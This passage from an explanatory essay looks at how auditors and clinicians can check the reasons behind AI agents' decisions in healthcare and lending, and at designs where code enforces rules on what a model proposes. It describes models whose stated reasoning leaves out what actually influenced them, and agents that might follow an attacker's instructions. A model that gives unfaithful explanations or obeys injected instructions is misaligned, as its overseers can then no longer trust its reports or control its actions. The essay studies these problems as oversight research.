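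A patient's opinion can be a good reason to change a diagnosis, since patients often know things that aren't in their records. But a doctor needs to know how much the model's answer depends on that opinion, because a doctor who already shares the patient's suspicion might otherwise treat the answer as independent confirmation.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) includes a prompt designed to make this kind of influence explicit. It tells the model that a user's tentative diagnosis is a suggestion, not a clinical finding. The model must explain its own diagnosis from the evidence and state whether the suggestion guided its judgement, agreed with its reasoning or was outweighed by other findings. A hospital could check these statements by rerunning the model without the suggestion. The hardest statement to assess is that the suggestion merely agreed with the model's reasoning, because the suggestion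 may have shaped that reasoning.

The thyroid experiment by Bürger and colleagues found that a smaller model's reasoning similarly omitted the patient's sex. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". A model that had reached the original answer by reasoning should have chosen the replacement. Accuracy fell for all six models, by 9 to 38 percentage points. The models are now old, and the study didn't measure faithfulness directly, but it shows that a correct medical answer can depend on a familiar set of options.

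Tests of clinical agents often don't examine the agents' reasons. *MedAgentBench* (2025) gave agents 300 tasks in a simulated health record system, such as finding a test result or ordering a treatment. The best model at the time completed about 70% of them. The benchmark checks only answers and actions, so an agent that orders the right test for a bad reason passes.

### Whether clinicians can catch a bad explanation

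The FDA's fourth condition assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation can reject a bad one. Clinicians have knowledge that most loan applicants lack. They can examine the patient, look up a guideline and notice that a recommended drug is unsafe. Critics doubt that clinicians can catch bad explanations of the model's own behaviour in the same way. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods can't reliably explain individual decisions, and that thorough validation is a better safeguard.

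Jabbour and colleagues tested the protection in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). They asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with a prediction from an AI model, and half of the clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted areas on the X-ray. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations for the biased models highlighted irrelevant areas, which should have warned the clinicians.

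| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, a difference that chance could explain. But highlighted areas are a crude form of explanation and contain no claims that a clinician can look up. Written reasons might be easier to check, but they can also be more persuasive.

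*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a later trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan were given six cases with written recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average and the others scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. All of the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, so training didn't prevent the errors from lowering their scores. The trial was small, and it didn't separate the effect of ChatGPT's explanations from that of its recommendations.

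These experiments suggest that giving clinicians an explanation is weak protection against a wrong recommendation, though they don't show that clinicians can't oversee AI. Clinicians are in a stronger position when the explanation cites something they can check outside the model. The nurse can confirm that the third patient takes a blood thinner and that dark stools are on the clinic's list of warning signs, but can't tell from reading the explanation whether ease of reply affected the ranking.

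The clinic could therefore have ordinary software move any message with a listed warning sign to the top, and let the agent order only the rest. It could also remove the estimated answering times from the agent's input. The agent might still infer from a message how long a reply would take, so the clinic would need to rerun the agent to check whether it still favoured messages that were quick to answer.

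## Can auditors do without the model's internal reasoning?

Auditors can do without the model's internal reasoning when they only need to know what an agent did and whether it had permission. They need it when a duty depends on the actual reason for a decision, unless the firm takes that decision away from the model. A firm can do this by having the model supply the facts and using fixed rules to make the decision. Auditors can then check how each decision follows from the facts, but the model can still get the facts wrong, and the agent can handle fewer situations.

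### When the reason doesn't matter

An agent breaks a rule if it exceeds its spending limit, opens a patient's record without permission, or refuses a borderline loan without involving a human, whether it misunderstood the rule or ignored it. Nian and colleagues built their audit framework around questions like whether an agent broke such a rule, which auditors can answer from a complete, tamper-evident log. The firm can often repair the damage without knowing the agent's reason, for example by reversing a payment that exceeded the limit and blocking the next one in code.

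A log of an agent's actions is not enough when the reason for an action determines whether it is lawful. For example, when a lender's policy leaves loan decisions to an agent's judgement, a refusal may be lawful if the applicant's unstable employment caused it, but not if their ethnicity did. The log would record the same actions in both cases.

### Whether people meet the same standard

People often can't explain their own decisions accurately either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, no shopper mentioned its position. Similarly, the language models that followed a pattern in answer positions didn't mention the pattern.

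Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that demanding more transparency of machines than of people may be a double standard. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed applicant than for a dishevelled one. Nobody requires the credit checker to explain the mental process behind that preference. Yet a UK House of Lords committee wanted to delay the deployment of AI systems with a substantial impact on people's lives if the systems couldn't give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of their decisions.

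Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation, but they want it to refer to beliefs and goals, as people's explanations to each other do. They consider an account of a system's internal machinery too long and technical for most purposes. This is persuasive as advice about what an explanation should contain. Most auditors would be satisfied with "The agent put the deadline above the referral rule" but not with a list of activations. But the auditor still has to check whether that sentence is true, and activations may be part of the evidence.

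In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill sets out the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, the concern that such AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

For agents, the first premise is partly right. An auditor can run a copy of the loan agent 200 times without the deadline, which nobody can do with a loan officer. But the auditor knows from experience how tired or hurried people behave, and has much less basis for guessing how an agent will fail.

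The second premise is weaker. One officer's quirks affect the applicants that officer sees, and other officers have different quirks. A lender that uses one model for every application applies the same quirks to all of them. It is also reasonable to ask for more evidence from a system that can easily provide it. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* likewise defends higher standards of transparency for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

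Lenders don't rely only on their loan officers' explanations, either. They can limit how much an officer may approve, have a colleague review refusals and compare decisions across groups of applicants. If agents should meet the same standard as people, lenders should apply the same controls to them rather than accept their stated reasons unchecked.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

One view is that a hospital should prefer the system with the best results, and that insisting on an explanation could harm patients. A lender could similarly judge its agent by the quality of its decisions. Doctors, after all, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They have also been misled by convincing theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast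 tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong.

This argument works best for something that stays the same after testing. A lithium tablet in a pharmacy is the same as one in a trial, but an agent can change when its provider updates the model or when a summary omits a rule. The lender also sees only some of the outcomes, because it doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

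Rare failures are another problem. Suppose the agent makes no serious errors in n independent test cases. The highest error rate p that is still reasonably consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

An agent that passes 3,000 tests without an error could still have an error rate as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 serious errors in a million applications. Errors that affect a small group are also hard to see in an average. If 1 applicant in 500 is paid in a foreign currency and the agent misreads every such payslip, its overall error rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points.

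The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble the tests. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Past patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care could have withheld it from patients with asthma, who needed it.

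The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. A defender of the medical argument could fairly reply that the hospital should have tested the network in its intended role, but somebody first has to notice that the role has changed. A lender faces the same risk if it tests an agent on straightforward applications and then lets it decide borderline ones.

### Models simple enough to read

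The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models, such as a short list of rules or a scoring sheet that adds up points, because a person can follow the whole calculation. Kingery (2019), in *Stop Gambling with Black Box and Explainable Models on High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that Rudin is also concerned about "explainable" models, which are black boxes with a separate explanation attached. Rudin argues that the explanation must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model.

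*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. These are real benefits for a doctor who has other evidence about the patient. Approximate explanations help less in an audit of one refusal, because that refusal may be one of the cases where the approximation fails.

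Rudin's advice can't be applied to a whole agent, because no short list of rules can read a badly scanned payslip or write to an applicant about a missing page. But the lender's policy needs only a ratio and two thresholds, so a language model adds nothing to that part of the decision. The lender could use the model to read the documents and ordinary code to apply the policy.

### Letting the model propose and fixed rules decide

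Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, describes an architecture for this called Agentic Redux. It works as follows:

1. Each agent receives only the part of a shared record that it needs for its job.
2. The agent proposes a change, such as submitting a claim. It may use a language model to choose the proposal.
3. A coordinating program, which Sterling calls the meta-agent, works out what the record would look like after the change.
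4. The program checks the result against a list of invariants, which are rules that must always hold.
5. If every invariant holds, the program makes the change. If one fails, it rejects the proposal or sends it to a human, depending on the rule.
6. The program adds one entry to a permanent log, with the action, the time, the outcome and any invariant that failed.

Sterling developed the design for billing under Arizona's public health coverage, which limits how often it pays for a "definitive" urine drug test, the more expensive kind. A patient whose last positive result was at least 90 days ago can have three tests in 90 days. A patient with a positive result in the past 30 days can have only one every 7 days.

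In Sterling's example, a patient in the first group has a negative definitive test on 23 March. On 26 March a cheaper test detects opioids, and the provider orders another definitive test. The programme won't pay for it, because the cheaper test has moved the patient into the stricter group. A billing agent with outdated information would treat the second definitive test as covered. The coordinating program has both the new result and the billing history, so it can reject the claim.

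Sterling proves that if the record satisfies every invariant at the start, it satisfies them after every later step, whatever the agents propose. The proof is by induction, since each step either leaves the record alone or replaces it with a version that has passed every check. An agent that hallucinates or follows an attacker's instructions therefore can't break an invariant. Sterling also proves that each decision adds exactly one log entry, which no later step alters.

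These guarantees hold only if the software implements the design correctly, and Sterling recommends adding a separate monitoring layer because real software has bugs. They are useful only if the invariants express the actual policy. A human who handles an exception may also override an invariant, although the log records this. The program also checks only what has been recorded, so if an agent recorded the positive result as negative, the claim would pass.

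The log doesn't contain the agent's reason for a proposal, and the invariants can't test that reason because each one depends only on what the record contains. Sterling supports the design with proofs and working code but reports no measurements of how accurately or quickly it handles claims.

The design is less flexible because an expert has to describe the field and its rules before the agents can start. The program also processes one proposal at a time, and all activity stops while a human decides on an exception. Some judgements can't be reduced to a checklist. Sterling notes that a human expert has to decide every time whether a reported security flaw is real.

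### Limiting what the model receives

Controlling an agent's input can answer some questions about its reasons. Sterling also proves that if two records differ only in parts outside an agent's share, the agent makes the same proposal, given the same model responses and random draws. So if a lender kept the deadline out of the agent's share, an auditor could confirm from the inputs alone that the deadline had no direct influence on a refusal.

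In NormCode, the planning language by Guan and colleagues, this restriction applies to every step of a plan. It also separates steps that call a model from steps that only move or select data by fixed rules, so an auditor can list the steps where a model made a judgement and concentrate on those.

Guan and colleagues report 100% accuracy in adding numbers of up to 150 digits. Python code did the arithmetic, so the result shows that the plan passed data between steps correctly but doesn't test a model's judgement. They also used a plan of about 50 steps to run NormCode's own compiler, which turns instructions into plans. They haven't yet compared NormCode with other ways of building agents.

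NormCode's compiler checks a plan's structure but not whether the plan does what its author wanted. A workflow that takes 10 lines of Python may take 30 in NormCode. Guan and colleagues consider NormCode a poor fit for simple tasks and for applications that need an immediate response.

Restricting inputs works only if the withheld information cannot reach the agent another way. A tool could fetch the deadline from another system, or an earlier step could pass on a note marked "urgent". A permitted fact can also reveal a withheld one, as an employer's name may reveal its location.

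### Strict limits and preferences

Some tasks require the model to write the final answer, so fixed rules can control only the evidence it receives. *Auditable by Construction* (Lunyakin, 2026) tested this approach on questions about companies' financial reports. The system uses an ontology, a formal description of the things in a field and how they relate, to link companies, reports, pages and financial concepts. It follows those links from the question to relevant passages, rejects every passage about another company, ranks the rest and gives the highest-ranked ones to a language model.

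Lunyakin compared the system with ordinary keyword search on 145 questions:

| Measure | Keyword search | Ontology-based system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| Citation score (1 is perfect) | 0.463 | 0.515 |
| Passages from the wrong company | 16.8% | 0% |
| Passages from the wrong period | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| Typical response time | 7.5 seconds | 8.3 seconds |

The citation score combines the share of an answer's citations that are correct with the share of the correct sources that the answer cites. The ontology-based system cited its sources better but did not answer more questions correctly. Both systems used a small model, and the automatic scoring was strict. In a more lenient review of 30 answers, a language model accepted 30% from the ontology-based system and 23% from keyword search, but the sample was too small to establish a difference.

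The system enforced the company limit strictly, and none of its 426 passages came from the wrong company. It treated the right period only as a ranking preference, and about a fifth of the passages came from the wrong period. For a question about Amazon's income in 2019, two of the top three passages were from 2017. A referral rule in a prompt is more like the period preference, because the model can weigh it against other things, while the same rule in code is like the company limit.

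The strict limit doesn't require an ontology. A simpler system of linked records also kept out other companies, and Lunyakin acknowledges that keyword search could do the same with a filter. The ontology did improve the citation score by 0.027 over the simpler system, a small difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

Every passage can be traced to a company, a report and a page if the links are correct. An early version of the system attached some passages to the wrong citation, although every chain of links looked complete. Lunyakin found the fault only because the audit counted failures as well as successes. Building an ontology also takes work from experts, and the study doesn't measure how much. The test used only 189 passages, so it doesn't show how well the system would work with a large company's records.

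### The loan agent, redesigned

The lender could combine these ideas in a new version of its agent:

1. Code collects the applicant's credit report, payslips and bank statements.
2. The model receives the documents, but not the deadline or the rest of the queue. It extracts each income and debt figure and gives the page it came from.
3. Code checks that each figure appears on that page and that the list includes every debt in the credit report. If a check fails, the case goes to a human.
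4. Code calculates the ratio and applies the policy.
5. Code saves the documents, the figures, the version of the policy and the outcome.

The policy itself takes only a few lines:

```
ratio = monthly_debts / monthly_income

if ratio > 0.43:
    decline
elif ratio >= 0.40:
    refer to a human
else:
    continue to the lender's other fixed checks
```

Suppose the disputed applicant pays $1,400 a month for a mortgage, $450 for a car and $200 on a credit card. The total is $2,050, which makes the ratio 41%, so the code refers the case. It can't decline the application with those figures, however close the deadline is.

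| Question | Original agent | Redesigned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule produced the outcome? | Uncertain, because the agent may have used a test of its own | The line of code that matches the ratio |
| Did the deadline matter? | Reruns give a probability | No, if it was absent from every input |
| Did the employer's location matter? | Reruns give a probability | Only if it changed the extracted figures |
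| Are the income and debts correct? | The auditor has to search the documents | The auditor can check each figure on its page |
| Why did the model leave out a debt? | Unknown | Still unknown |

The last question matters because small errors can change the outcome. At an income of $5,000, the code refers applicants to a human if their debts are between $2,000 and $2,150. If the model missed just over $50 of this applicant's debts, the case would skip human review. If it added just over $100, the code would decline the application. In both cases, the log would show that the code applied the policy correctly, even though the debt figure was wrong.

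The credit report would reveal a credit card that the model left out, but perhaps not a monthly child support payment on page 9 of a bank statement. The log would show that the model received the whole statement, but not whether it overlooked the payment or decided that the payment wasn't a debt. The lender could require the model to list every regular payment and label it as a debt or not. An auditor could then tell an omission from a wrong label, but still wouldn't know the reason for either.

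Calculating income also requires judgement. If the applicant averages $600 a month in overtime and the model counts it, the ratio falls from 41% to about 37%. A model that counted overtime more readily for applicants from some neighbourhoods than others could discriminate without ever making a lending decision. The lender can reduce this risk with a written rule, such as counting overtime only if the applicant received it in each of the past six months. It can also test for discrimination by changing the address on the documents and checking whether the extracted figures change.

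Such tests are easier than tests of the original agent because most of the figures have a correct answer. A reviewer could check 300 random files by hand and, if they found no errors, be 95% confident that the error rate was below about 1%. Nobody can check in the same way whether the original agent was right to call someone's employment "unstable".

### A narrower agent or weaker evidence

The redesigned system is closer to a workflow than an agent, because code now chooses most of the steps. It can't take account of an applicant who starts a better-paid job next month unless the lender has written a rule for that. The lender can refer such cases to human reviewers, but their time costs money. Suppose the redesigned system refers 200 applications a day and the original agent would refer 50. At 15 minutes each, that is 50 hours of work a day instead of 12.5. In return, the lender avoids 150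 decisions a day whose reasons it could only estimate.

Some tasks can't be handled entirely by written rules. A clinic that uses an agent to rank patient messages by urgency can write a rule for messages that mention dark stools, but it can't list every way a patient might describe an emergency. If the agent ranks the remaining messages by judgement, the clinic has to rerun it, check past results and perhaps use a model trained to write more informative reasoning. The clinic would then know how the agent tends to rank messages, but often not why it put a particular patient last.

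A firm can make a different choice for each step. The lender could let the model decide which missing document to request, because a poor request does little harm and the applicant can reply. It could also let the model send unusual applications to a human but never refuse one. The lender owes a refused applicant an accurate reason, so if it can't establish the model's reason well enough to state it, a written rule or a person should make the decision.
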